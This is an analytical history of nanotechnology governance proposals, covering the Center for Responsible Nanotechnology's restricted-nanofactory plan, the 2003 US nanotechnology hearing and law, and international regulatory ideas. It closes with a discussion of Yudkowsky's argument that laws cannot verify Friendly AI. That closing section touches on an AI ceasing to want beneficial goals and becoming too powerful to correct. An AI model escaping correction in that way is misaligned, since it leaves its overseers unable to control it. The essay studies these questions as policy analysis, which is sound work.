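Weapons would be easier to build than grey goo, and governments would pay for them. Treder (2006), in *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production*, shared Drexler's fear that countries could multiply their arsenals within days. He thought production would be too fast for this arms race ever to stabilize as the nuclear one had. Speed alone doesn't prove that, because a country can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive one, however quickly its rival can build more. But fast production would make any estimate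 of a rival's strength outdated within days, and a government that expects to be far behind next week has a reason to attack now.

The founders also feared a monopoly. They told Cascio (2006), in the interview *Revolution in a Box*, that even a medium-sized country would become a superpower if it alone had the technology, and quite possibly the only superpower if it was ruthless enough. When Cascio asked what "responsible" nanotechnology meant, they put preventing an arms race first and a monopoly second, ahead of sharing the benefits, protecting the environment and avoiding economic disruption.

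They expected the change to be abrupt, and Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, showed why with a calculation. A scanning probe microscope, which can already move single atoms, weighs about two kilograms. If it placed ten carbon atoms a second, it would take about 10^25 seconds to make its own weight in product, far longer than the age of the universe. A smaller tool has less mass to reproduce and moves faster, so a tool ten times smaller is about 10,000 times as productive for its weight. A tool a million times smaller could make its own weight in about ten seconds. (Phoenix gave 10^26 seconds and 100 seconds, but his assumptions lead to a tenth of each.) Output could therefore stay negligible through years of research and then become enormous.

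Treder expected many jobs to disappear when desktop nanofactories replaced factories, wholesalers and shippers. He also thought borders would be hard to police, because a traveller could carry a penny-sized nanofactory into a country that prohibited them and use it to build larger ones.

### A nanofactory that makes only approved products

*Safe Utilization* began as a response to an earlier study by Reynolds that treated regulation as a single scale from relinquishment to no restriction. Phoenix and Treder thought there were two things to control: the ability to manufacture and the products. A car built by a nanofactory could not turn into grey goo any more than a steel car could, so regulators could judge most products as they do now. The nanofactory needed stricter control because it could make weapons or more nanofactories.

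Fabricators fixed inside the proposed nanofactory would make tiny blocks, and other machinery would join these into bigger blocks until the product was complete. The user would give all instructions through one interface, and the designers could build restrictions into it.

One way to restrict a nanofactory was to install a fixed set of designs that the user could not add to. Phoenix and Treder considered this fairly reliable but not very useful, and they worried that someone might open the machine and reprogram it. They preferred to connect every nanofactory to a central controller, which would have to authorise each job. A machine that lost its connection could permanently disable itself. The controller would track each machine's location, detect tampering immediately, and could remotely shut down a whole model if it turned out to have a security flaw.

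Every design in the central library would carry a cryptographic signature, a code that only the library could produce but any nanofactory could check. Nanofactories would refuse to build a design without a valid signature. Designs could also come with conditions. A nanofactory might make certain medical tools only at a doctor's request, or a commercial product only after the user had paid. Local authorities could have a design marked with the areas where making it was prohibited.

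Software would limit what people could invent. Designers would work with ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms on each side, or a billion atoms in all. Phoenix and Treder thought blocks this big could not manipulate molecules, so nobody could put them together into a new kind of nanofactory. A program would check each design for stored energy, mechanical soundness and computing power. Even children could safely invent robots this way, but more powerful products would require an engineering certificate.

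The size of the blocks gives less protection than this suggests. A billion atoms is also Drexler's generous estimate for a complete replicator, so a block could in principle contain an assembler and everything it needs to copy itself. The safety comes from Phoenix and Treder's added condition that no block may contain molecule-building machinery. The people who design and approve the blocks would therefore need at least as much supervision as the people who use them.

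Any nanofactory made by a restricted one would have the same restrictions, so Phoenix and Treder were willing to let people copy restricted nanofactories without limit. The Foresight Guidelines had left open whether a nanofactory counts as a product or a development tool. Phoenix and Treder's proposal would treat a restricted nanofactory as a product that anyone could have, and an unrestricted one as a development tool that hardly anyone could have.

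The scheme has very little tolerance for failure, as Phoenix and Treder recognised. Anyone who got one nanofactory to make unapproved products could use it to build an unrestricted nanofactory and give away copies. If each copied itself once a day, one could become about a billion in a month. Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", and pointed to the cryptography in smart cards and digital rights management. However, people have broken many digital rights management systems for music and films. Record companies can survive some piracy, but a single successful break might be enough to defeat the Center's plan.

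Drexler and Phoenix supported this kind of design in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Institute of Physics published in 2004. They argued that nanofactories, which would make more nanofactories only on command, could match the growth of self-replicating machines with machinery that did not need to move about, live off natural resources or mutate gradually. They did not claim that dangerous replicators were impossible, and they still wanted building them prohibited.

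They considered weapons the greater problem and thought it belonged with military competition and arms control. When the paper came out, Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of grey goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

### Three systems of ethics

The safety of a nanofactory that makes only approved products depends on the people who approve them. Phoenix had already concluded that these people could not all belong to the same kind of institution.

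Phoenix took the idea from Jane Jacobs's *Systems of Survival*, which described two sets of rules, one for people who guard things and one for people who trade them. In *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications*, Phoenix (2002) added a third for people who share information. By "ethics" he meant the rules an institution sets for its members rather than personal morals.

| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
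|---|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | Armies, police, governments | Companies, shops | Open-source programmers, hobbyists |
| Goal | Safety | Profit | Freedom |
| Suits situations where | One side gains what the other loses | Both sides gain | Copying is nearly free, so benefits have no fixed limit |
| Planning horizon | Decades | Years | Months |
| Openness | Secretive | Partly open | Very open |
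| Use of force | Common | Discouraged | Unthinkable |

People who follow Guardian ethics value loyalty, obedience and tradition. They may deceive and take revenge but may not trade, because a guard who takes money endangers the people he protects. Commercial ethics require honesty, efficiency and respect for contracts, and forbid force. People who follow Information ethics publish what they know, credit authors and care little about ownership. Phoenix's usual example was a programmer who works past two in the morning on someone else's free software. The Finnish blog post *Kolme systeemiä* (2005) printed extracts from a later version of the Center's paper, which described the same systems more simply as taking, trading and sharing.

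Molecular manufacturing would raise problems of every kind at once. Phoenix wanted Guardians to prevent the worst weapons and clean up after any they failed to prevent. Companies would pay for much of the development and make products that were easy to use. Information groups would design things and give them away, including things for people who could not pay. He thought each group would do badly alone, because Guardians would try to control everything, companies had no obligation to people without money, and neither companies nor hobbyists could be trusted to take enough precautions.

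Phoenix also thought that no organisation could follow all the rules, because the rules contradict each other. An organisation that switched between them would leave its own members unsure what to expect. He repeated Jacobs's example of a police department that tried to become more efficient by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, and got many false arrests. Jacobs called such mixtures "monstrous moral hybrids". Phoenix's other examples were the Mafia, which combines trade with force, and the Soviet Union, which ran commerce by command.

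The police example is a good warning about incentives, but Phoenix generally looked at cases where mixing the systems had gone wrong, and those cases can't show that mixing always goes wrong. His own model for sharing nanofactories was the internet, which a government agency created and companies and volunteers then built up. So a Guardian institution can evidently start something open, as long as it later lets others take part.

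### Who would run it?

The Center publicly called for a global administration in October 2003, shortly after Treder had presented the plan at an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany, in a paper titled "Three Systems of Ethics: A Proposed Application for Effective Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology". In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder admitted that the body was not needed yet. The Center believed that no existing institution could manage all the benefits and risks, and he thought a new one might take twenty years to create. In KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), he added that the technology might arrive in ten or fifteen years. If both estimates were right, the administration would be five to ten years late even if governments started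 immediately.

Phoenix gave the fullest description of the organisation in the Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology*, a post based on discussions with Robert Chappell. He seems to have written it before his papers on ethics, because he was still using "Librarian" as a placeholder name for the Information group. The organisation would have a branch for each system, and each branch would work out its own answer to a policy question before bargaining with the others.

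The Guardian branch would include representatives of all the major industrial nations and as many other nations as possible. The Commercial branch might be a large consortium of companies. Phoenix did not say who would sit in the Information branch or who would choose them. Scientists and ethicists would advise every branch but would not make policy. He did not specify a voting rule, a way to break a deadlock, or who would pay for the administration.

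This design is also hard to reconcile with the theory. In December 2002 Phoenix wrote that even keeping several branches within one organisation would be difficult, and that a problem needing more than one system of ethics required several organisations. In its 2003 call, the Center asked for a "collaborative international administrative structure", which could mean one organisation or several.

The body's duties would include surveillance, enforcement and inspections of military programmes. Phoenix did not explain what the inspectors would look for. The central controller could locate every authorised nanofactory but would receive no signal from a rival's nanofactory. Phoenix expected that a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers to use force against "random people or property", and thought it crucial that nobody could corrupt it. He gave no procedure for starting or challenging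 a search.

Phoenix was more specific about sharing the benefits. A tabletop nanofactory might weigh two pounds and use less than a dollar's worth of methanol to make another, so it would be cheap enough to give away. People could have one at home or use one at a local service bureau. Companies could still charge for their own designs, but anyone could make a freely donated design with little or no tax or royalty. Phoenix thought this would relieve poverty. He also considered it necessary for security, because people who could not get a useful nanofactory legally would look for an illegal one, and smuggling would be impossible to stop. He did not discuss how people who lost their jobs to nanofactories would earn a living.

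### A state that wants weapons

If a government without molecular manufacturing asked the administration for a nanofactory, it would probably get one, since the plan depends on wide distribution. The government could then make as many copies of the nanofactory as it liked, and these would produce computers, vehicles and medical equipment from the approved catalogue.

The government then submits a design for a missile, but no nanofactory in the country will build it because the design has no signature. The administration would presumably reject an application for approval, although Phoenix and Treder never listed the weapons they wanted to forbid. They wrote that national security would require limits on weapons, but did not say whether the existing military powers would have to accept the same limits as everyone else. Without an answer, it is difficult to see why the government would consider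 a refusal fair.

A government's engineers could try to disguise a weapon. The automatic check on stored energy might detect a warhead, but it would be less likely to flag a light cargo aircraft that soldiers later load with ordinary explosives. A government that could produce thousands of these aircraft would gain a lot of military power without breaking a rule.

If the engineers opened a nanofactory to remove its restrictions, the controller would be alerted immediately and the machine would disable itself. Phoenix and Treder expected a failed attempt to lead to the "immediate arrest of the perpetrator". The threat of arrest might deter a criminal gang, but in this case the perpetrator is the government that employs the police. The administration could perhaps remotely shut down every nanofactory in the country. This would be a severe sanction, but it would affect hospitals as well as the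 army, and a government that expected it could stockpile supplies first.

The last option is a secret programme that uses instruments and computers from the authorised nanofactories. Phoenix and Treder warned that a second development project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. The built-in controls would not help here, so inspectors would have to find the programme and somebody would have to be willing to stop it by force. Phoenix and Treder did not say who would decide to use force, or what would happen if the accused state had allies in the Guardian branch. The plan is therefore weaker against states, which they feared most, than against individuals and criminals.

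### How the plan differed from the Foresight Guidelines

The Center wanted governments, companies and information groups to create a permanent institution before the technology arrived. The institution would continue to authorise individual products long after the research ended. The Foresight Institute instead wanted developers to act first, by adopting a voluntary code while they did the research.

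The methods of enforcement also differed. A laboratory that ignored the Guidelines might lose its insurance discount or its access to other people's tools, whereas a user who broke the Center's rules would find that their machine stopped working. The Center's enforcement would be much stronger once everyone was using its nanofactories. Until then, it would be no more able to compel a reluctant government than the Foresight Institute was, and the founders' hopes depended on who would build the first nanofactory.

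### The objections

The body that the Center proposed looks rather like the monopoly the Center feared, because whoever ran the central controller could cut off a country's manufacturing. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by the Center's founders, Treder and Phoenix, included oppressive worldwide government among the dangers and said only that some form of international regulation "may be required". Phoenix's safeguard was a balance of power between branches with different aims. But in his sketch, the Commercial branch or a parallel organisation would control deployment. The other branches could argue with it, but he didn't say how they could overrule it.

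At the 2005 workshop where Treder presented his plan, the philosopher Max More objected to regulation more generally. In *Proactionary Nano-Policy*, More (2006) pointed out that a regulator who approves a harmful drug may make the front page, while hardly anyone hears about a useful drug kept off the market. Regulators therefore tend to be too cautious, and a global one might impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone. He also remarked that no terrorist would submit a device to the United Nations for review. He preferred industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards, an approach close to the Foresight Institute's.

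The Center's answer to the point about terrorists was that a restricted nanofactory would not make the device, whether or not the terrorist asked permission. This works as long as the terrorist cannot get an unrestricted one. The Center agreed with More that too much restriction was dangerous, mainly because it would create a black market. More's point about caution is harder to answer, because the people approving designs would get the blame for any disaster but have little to fear from rejecting a useful invention.

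Getting the body started would be difficult even if everyone liked the design. Treder thought that the safest course "in an ideal world" was a single international programme in which all countries developed the technology together, leaving them no one to race against. But a country that believes it is ahead gives up its lead by joining, and one that suspects the others of cheating has reason to keep its own programme. Phoenix wrote that every participant would have to see joining as in its own interest, which would take unusual humility and a lot of education about the dangers. This accurately describes what the plan needed, but not how to achieve it. Treder said in 2003 that designing the system would be extremely difficult and putting it into practice harder still.

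The Center's founders told Cascio that they wanted molecular manufacturing developed as fast as it could be done safely, because the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development. They applied the same reasoning to covert development, arguing that if the international programme finished first and gave everyone a capable nanofactory, few people would have a motive to build their own. This is persuasive about people who want cheap goods, but the nanofactory's main safety feature is that it won't make weapons, so it will not satisfy a government that wants them.

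### The task force

The Center was an all-volunteer organisation, and by 2005 it was looking for help. The Foresight Institute and Battelle, a large non-profit research company, had begun work on a technical roadmap for molecular manufacturing. Treder expected the roadmap to speed up development, so the Center decided to organise matching work on policy. It announced its Global Task Force that August, and more than 60 people joined.

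Treder planned to use the Delphi method, in which organisers question a panel of experts in several rounds and show them a summary of their answers between rounds. The experts would first decide which problems mattered. Separate groups would then compare economic, military, environmental and social policies to see where solving one problem made another worse. Finally, the Center would publish recommendations and promote them to institutions that could carry them out.

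The Center set up a task force to develop comprehensive recommendations, and its first results were essays about the dangers. According to the Center's announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published eleven essays in March 2006 and planned a second set for its next issue. Tom Cowper wrote about policing, Phoenix about the need for limits, and Ray Kurzweil about dangers and defences. J. Storrs Hall asked whether artificial intelligence was close to a takeoff. The comprehensive recommendations don't seem to have followed.

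Freitas's essay, whose subtitle was the question of whether molecular manufacturing is "too dangerous to allow", came closest to a policy. He thought some of it was, and proposed banning only the most dangerous systems and regulating the rest according to risk. He also repeated the case against a complete ban that he had made with Merkle. He pointed out that societies already regulate many technologies this way. For example, anyone can buy a highway flare, skyrockets often require a licence, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a handful of countries. In 2000 he had called for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for their own materials, though he wanted computer simulations of them to continue.

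To show what a wider ban might do, Freitas quoted Reynolds on a British law of 1875 that stopped private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds blamed the law for German missiles later falling on London "rather than the other way around". The example is weaker than it sounds, because the missiles came from a German military programme almost seventy years later, and the law did not stop the British government from having its own programme.

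Freitas's graded system makes sense when different factories make the flares and the bombs. But a single unrestricted nanofactory could make both, so regulators could not treat the products differently unless they controlled the machine. His proposal therefore needs something like the Center's restricted nanofactory, or at least a reliable way to find unrestricted ones.

It is unclear when the Center stopped working. In November 2007 its website advertised presentations from a recent conference as new. A June 2020 copy of the site still had a donation button and described a series of nanotechnology scenarios as new, with no indication of when that notice was posted.

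## Did governments take up any of these proposals?

No government seems to have adopted the Foresight Guidelines or pursued the international administration that the Center proposed. The United States came closest in 2003, when Congress heard from two supporters of molecular manufacturing and then passed a law ordering a study of whether self-replicating machines needed rules. The same law mentions AI that surpasses humans. But officials were already turning to a more immediate problem, the possible toxicity of very small particles, and the regulations they eventually wrote deal with those particles.

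### The hearing of April 2003

On 9 April 2003, the US House Science Committee held a hearing on H.R. 766, a bill to fund and coordinate federal nanotechnology research. The hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), lists four witnesses. Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute spoke about molecular manufacturing. The other two were Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment, and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said that he did not share the fear of grey goo but worried that the debate itself might turn into grey goo.

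Peterson's one suggestion for the bill was that supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing present their technical cases to a group of unbiased physicists. She thought that neither a serious research project nor a useful study of the consequences could begin until someone had settled whether the technology was feasible.

She considered deliberate abuse the most serious danger. To reduce it, she recommended an open international research programme, with broad cooperation among the democracies and a parallel project on verifying arms control. She also argued that delay could make things worse. A molecular manufacturing project in 2003 would have to be large, and so easy for other countries to monitor, but as laboratory tools improved everywhere, smaller projects could succeed in places that were hard to monitor.

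This is a better argument against delay than the Foresight Institute's claim about a 99.99 percent ban, because it explains how a small group might succeed. But it is hard to reconcile with another part of her testimony, where she warned that it would be "militarily disastrous" if no democracy developed the technology first. A government that believes this has a reason to keep its laboratories closed to inspectors.

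Kurzweil quoted several of the Foresight Guidelines in his written testimony, which put them in the congressional record. He presented the rule against replicators that can survive in the wild as "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which developers give up particular dangerous machines instead of a whole field. Like Reynolds, he thought the rules would work better against accidents than against a determined opponent. For example, under the broadcast architecture, designers could prevent a machine from passing the full instructions on to its copies by giving it too little memory to store them, but an attacker could build the machine with more memory.

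He concluded that defenders would have to keep improving their technology, as they had with computer viruses. Winner objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, while the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the biosphere. This is a good objection, because an ecosystem can't be restored from a backup as a wiped computer can.

The witnesses also disagreed about the state of the science. Kurzweil told the committee that there was now a consensus that molecular assembly was feasible, while Peterson wanted a review because there was no consensus. Colvin said that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines, and that none of the federal programme's technical goals involved them. Together, their testimony gave legislators little reason to start writing rules for replicators.

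Colvin wanted the committee to look at materials already on sale. Anyone who had used sunscreen in the past year had probably put nanoscale ceramics on their skin, and nobody knew whether this was harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency was spending about $5 million a year on nanotechnology, mostly on using it to clean up the environment, and had set aside only $500,000 the year before to study its environmental effects. She asked Congress to reserve five percent of nanotechnology research money for societal, ethical and environmental studies, following the example of the Human Genome Project. Kurzweil supported a similar share.

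### Superhuman AI in a nanotechnology law

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, used his five minutes to ask about AI. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and pointed out that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He then asked each witness how long it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's, and advised them to pick a number long enough that nobody would hold them to it.

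Kurzweil said 26 years (2029), Colvin said 45 (2048), and Peterson said 25 to 30, adding that she was surprised the question had come up there. Winner said he hoped it would never happen, and asked why public money should go towards producing a race of "post-humans".

When the committee amended the bill, Sherman sponsored language making clear that research on societal concerns included the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. He and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, also asked for the five percent set-aside, but the committee voted it down. In The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), Sherman called the vote shortsighted and said that this time "the Einsteins out there" should give the public more than six years' notice.

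The House passed the bill in May after almost three hours of debate, mainly about the possible effects on society, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). Winner had more success than Sherman and Bell. He had proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear evidence and write policy advice. In Technopolis' *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003), he reported that the House had adopted the Republican version of the idea.

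President George W. Bush signed the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* in December 2003. Section 2(b)(10) requires the national programme to ensure that researchers and officials consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns while developing nanotechnology, including its potential use "in enhancing human intelligence and in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Sherman's amendment is the likely source, although the wording differs from the phrase in the news report.

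The clause covers AI only when nanotechnology is used to build it, as in Drexler's idea of copying a brain. Its reach could still be wide because, as Kurzweil had pointed out, ordinary electronics already had features small enough to count as nanotechnology under some definitions.

But the clause only requires people to consider the subject. The Act lists ways to do so, including a research programme, work at the federally funded nanotechnology centres, and public discussions such as citizens' panels. It sets no limit on AI research and reserves no share of the budget for studying it.

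Section 5(c) was more specific and ordered the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, to assess whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development. The topics included self-replicating machines, their release in natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. Apart from AI, these topics closely resemble the headings in the Foresight Guidelines, and the section is the closest that the nanotechnology proposals came to government policy.

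Peterson also got something like her feasibility review, but the review in section 5(b) was about "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up by themselves because of their shapes and charges. Chemists already knew that this worked for many structures. The dispute was over whether a machine could put molecules where a designer wanted them.

Some of the social research went ahead in 2005, when the National Science Foundation funded centres at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, to study nanotechnology in society. The Act seems to have led to no rules about AI. Its authorisations for agency funding ended with fiscal year 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but many of its other provisions have no end date. The AI clause was still in the U.S. Code (2018) and remained after the 2022 amendments.

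### From assemblers to particles

In the same week Bush signed the Act, *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley had set out his objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control many atoms around the site at once. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

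Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and enzymes and ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things without grasping atoms one at a time. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said that his machines would work without water or enzymes. Smalley then accused him of ignoring chemistry, because pushing two molecules together does not ensure the desired reaction.

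Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler had not designed. But Smalley was right to want more than mechanical positioning. Drexler could cite calculations and living cells, but no working machine that made a useful range of products without water. Khushf thought the dispute might partly be a squabble between disciplines, with chemists on one side and computer scientists and systems engineers on the other.

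The dispute mattered to policy because governments would not need to regulate the machine if it could not exist. Bell, a member of Congress whose district included Rice University, had become interested in nanotechnology after hearing Smalley talk about strong, lightweight materials.

By then the word "nanotechnology" had come to cover much more than Drexler's project. Many people used it for anything with features between 1 and 100 nanometres across, and Khushf reported that some researchers had redefined their work to qualify for funding, which came to $774 million from the US federal government in 2003. Most of this research had nothing to do with assemblers, but much of it produced new materials whose size could make them behave differently in the body. Colvin's example was silver, which is harmless as a bracelet but turns people blue if they swallow enough of it as nanoscale particles.

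The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, discussed self-replicating machines in a short annex. The academies found no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. They proposed much more about nanoparticles. They wanted factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until more was known, and regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance.

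*A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review, covered Drexler's calculations as well as self-assembly. The committee neither refuted the calculations nor relied on them, and recommended funding researchers who could support the theory with experiments. This was a reasonable answer to Peterson's question, but it gave officials nothing definite to write rules about. A rule on copying errors in a replicator, for instance, needs an estimate of how often the errors would occur.

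The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, set up a technical committee on nanotechnologies, TC 229, in 2005. It began with groups on terminology, measurement, and health, safety and the environment. None was about self-replicating machines. Their work was useful for regulating particles, because a government can't require a company to report its nanomaterials until both agree on what counts as one and how to measure it.

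The regulations that followed were mostly additions to existing laws on chemicals and consumer products. Since 2013, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to put "nano" after any nanomaterial in a product's ingredient list. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency required companies to report information about certain nanoscale chemicals they made or processed. Since 2020, companies that register chemicals in the European Union have had to provide safety information on the nanoscale forms. This approach is close to what Kurzweil recommended for particles in 2003, when he said that existing regulation would be enough with some strengthening. These laws do not include design rules for replicators.

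### A treaty that starts small

*International Regulatory Regimes for Nanotechnology*, a preliminary draft by Abbott, Gopalan and two other international lawyers at Arizona State University, proposed a more gradual approach than the Center's, starting with loose arrangements and making them stricter as people learned more. A 2005 survey had found no international agreements specifically on nanotechnology, and few formal arrangements of any kind beyond ISO's technical work. Representatives of 25 governments and the European Union had met in June 2004, but mainly agreed to keep talking.

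At first, researchers and companies would write their own codes of conduct, and national regulators would share information. Governments could then turn the practices that worked into soft law, meaning recommendations or guidelines that aren't legally binding. They might next adopt a framework convention, a binding treaty that initially requires little more than cooperating on research and exchanging information but has a procedure for adding specific duties later. Countries protected the ozone layer this way, agreeing first on a general convention and then on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-damaging chemicals. Strict treaties, perhaps drawing on lessons from arms control, would come only if serious dangers became clear.

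Past treaties made Abbott and colleagues doubt that governments would go through difficult negotiations over hypothetical risks. When countries agreed in 2001 to ban twelve long-lasting pollutants under the Stockholm Convention, all of them were already prepared to do so. The Montreal Protocol became feasible only after DuPont, the main manufacturer of the chemicals it restricted, had found commercial alternatives. The Center was asking for an even stronger institution, with its own inspectors and police, to deal with a machine that had not been built.

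The gradual approach also has a weakness, because it depends on evidence of danger arriving slowly enough for governments to respond. The ozone layer thinned over years, and scientists could measure it. Phoenix expected molecular manufacturing to arrive much more abruptly. If he was right, governments might still have been exchanging information when the first nanofactory started operating. They would at least have had a treaty to amend, which the Center's plan could not offer without a way to persuade countries to join.

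### Were the proposals ever tested?

The engineering controls have never been tested, because nobody has built a replicator or a nanofactory. It is therefore unknown whether encrypted blueprints would have stopped machines from evolving, or how long the Center's central controller would have lasted before someone broke into it. The international administration never had anything to oversee. It would be a mistake to cite any of these proposals as a failed experiment in governing technology or as a model that worked.

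Other parts of the plans did not depend on the machines. Research agencies could have required grant recipients to follow the Foresight Guidelines, as Von Ehr suggested, and governments could have opened talks on an administration when the Center called for one in October 2003. Neither happened, because supporters of the proposals failed to persuade people. They had not even convinced most scientists that the technology was possible. Their failure is weak evidence about how well the rules would have worked.

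On the evidence they had, officials were right to deal with particles first. People were already putting them on their skin, and more than twenty years later there is still no nanofactory to regulate. But the Center argued for starting early because a suitable institution might take longer to create than the machine, and neither fact refutes that. Governments waited, and the delay has caused them no problems so far because nobody has built a nanofactory.

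## Why did the Singularity Institute decline to copy the Foresight Guidelines?

The Singularity Institute published guidelines for AI in 2001, but it did not want governments to enforce them and did not write them so that an inspector could check compliance. Yudkowsky thought rules like the Foresight Institute's for nanotechnology would not work for AI. He argued that an inspector could find out whether an engineer had encrypted a replicator's blueprint, but not whether a programmer had understood how to make an AI benevolent. This is a strong argument against laws about how an AI should think, but a much weaker one against laws about who may build an AI, what the builders must disclose or how much computing power they may use.

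### What an inspector could not check

The argument comes near the end of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), after some 200 pages on how to design Friendly AI, meaning AI with reliably beneficial goals. For comparison he took the Foresight rule that designers should encrypt a replicator's blueprint, which keeps copying errors from producing machines that evolve. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

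1. An inspector can check the encryption rule fairly easily, because it describes a property of the machine.
2. With more effort, an inspector could also check some of the features that Yudkowsky recommended for an AI. One was "external reference semantics", under which the AI treats its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence, much as it treats information from its senses.
3. Other requirements concern the programmers themselves. They and the AI must keep working towards the same ends instead of treating each other as opponents, which he called "unity of will". They must also avoid rationalising when they explain its goals to it, or the AI may later have a "philosophical crisis". Yudkowsky saw no way to verify either of these.
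4. Features that an inspector can see reveal little about how an AI works. Researchers had often promoted programs as built like the human brain when an earthworm's brain would have been a generous comparison.
5. A legal requirement would therefore produce imitations. Yudkowsky compared it to a law requiring modular code, meaning software in separate parts that a programmer can change one at a time. Programmers who understand the idea will try to follow it anyway. The law can only force the others to write code that looks modular.
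6. So no law could be objectively verifiable in court and also guarantee that those who obeyed it would produce a Friendly AI.

The Foresight rule is a little harder to check than Yudkowsky assumed, because with some encryption methods a single copying error still causes only a single change. But an inspector could find out whether a machine complied by altering one bit of its stored blueprint and seeing what it decodes. AI was still a different case, because nobody had a comparable test for an AI's goals, and a mistake in them might not show until the AI was too powerful to correct.

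However, Yudkowsky was arguing against laws, and the Foresight Guidelines were voluntary, so his reasoning doesn't rule out a voluntary code for AI. He accepted that a list of design features, test problems and performance measures might help people judge a project, but he did not want anyone to rely on the list alone, since a team could satisfy every item without understanding the reasons for any of them.

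### Review boards, Congress and a ban

Yudkowsky also doubted that whoever wrote the rules would choose good ones. In 2001 most discussion was about restraining AIs or giving them "Asimov Laws", named after the unbreakable rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Yudkowsky called this the adversarial attitude, because it assumes that an AI naturally wants to dominate people and that engineers must hold it back. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". He thought such features were reassuring but useless, because "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

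He expected officials with this attitude to do real damage because they would see many of the features he recommended, such as an AI's ability to modify itself, as loopholes to close. He wanted to see Congress understand the theory before anyone made plans that relied on that understanding, though he did not say this was impossible.

Yudkowsky argued that to do any good, a review board must be more competent than at least one leading project. It doesn't have to be more competent than the best researchers, or even the average ones. But he weighed that benefit against the harm the board would do by imposing its ideas on all the other projects. He preferred to trust the process by which the brightest researchers end up with the most advanced projects. He asked why a committee that could not solve the problem of building AI would solve the problem of making AI friendly.

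By Yudkowsky's own test, the case for a board gets stronger as the number of projects grows. Suppose each leading project independently has a one in ten chance of being less competent than the board. The chance that at least one is less competent is 27 percent with three projects and 65 percent with ten. Yudkowsky also assumed that reviewers have to be as clever as the people they review, but an auditor who could never run a company may still notice that its accounts don't add up. A board could similarly catch carelessness, though it would be less likely to catch a subtle mistake in the theory.

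His other objections were political. He thought that making one theory official would slow progress on all of them, including his own, because people would compete for influence instead of arguing about ideas. He also thought that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" was a poor principle for a society, since it stops working as soon as somebody else says the same thing.

Yudkowsky also rejected relinquishment, in a direct reply to Joy's article. He distinguished technologies such as cloning from "catalytic" ones such as AI and nanotechnology. Opponents of cloning succeed if they keep it rare, but a ban on a catalytic technology fails if anyone develops it even once. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we", and that if it were, it could more easily end world hunger. He argued that computers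 would keep improving during a ban, so AI would come within reach of countries that ignored it, then of smaller groups, and eventually of a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who proposed to stop computers from improving should first try to abolish nuclear weapons, as a test.

This resembles the Foresight Institute's claim that a 99.99 percent ban would fail, but Yudkowsky was more careful. He acknowledged that a ban might delay the technology by a few years, and asked whether the delay was worth having if a government or group that defied the ban then got the technology first. He also expected a ban to drive the remaining projects out of public view and stop academics from sharing ideas about safety.

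Yudkowsky was less fair about his opponents' motives. He wrote that people who hear of a threat would sooner run the other way than make a "10-degree course change", and he thought this made advocates of relinquishment unlikely to plan for failure. He offered no evidence about the actual advocates. One of his critics later pointed out that Joy himself doubted that a ban on AI would work, because people would want the benefits.

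### Selective support

Yudkowsky wanted informal pressure from people who understood the theory and were free to judge how well a project was doing, instead of formal requirements. He combined this with what he called selective support, which means speeding up the technology one wants first instead of restricting the others. To do this, the Institute started its own Friendly AI project, spread the theory as widely as it could, and urged other projects to take Friendliness seriously. It also wanted Friendly AI to arrive before other powerful technologies, including molecular manufacturing.

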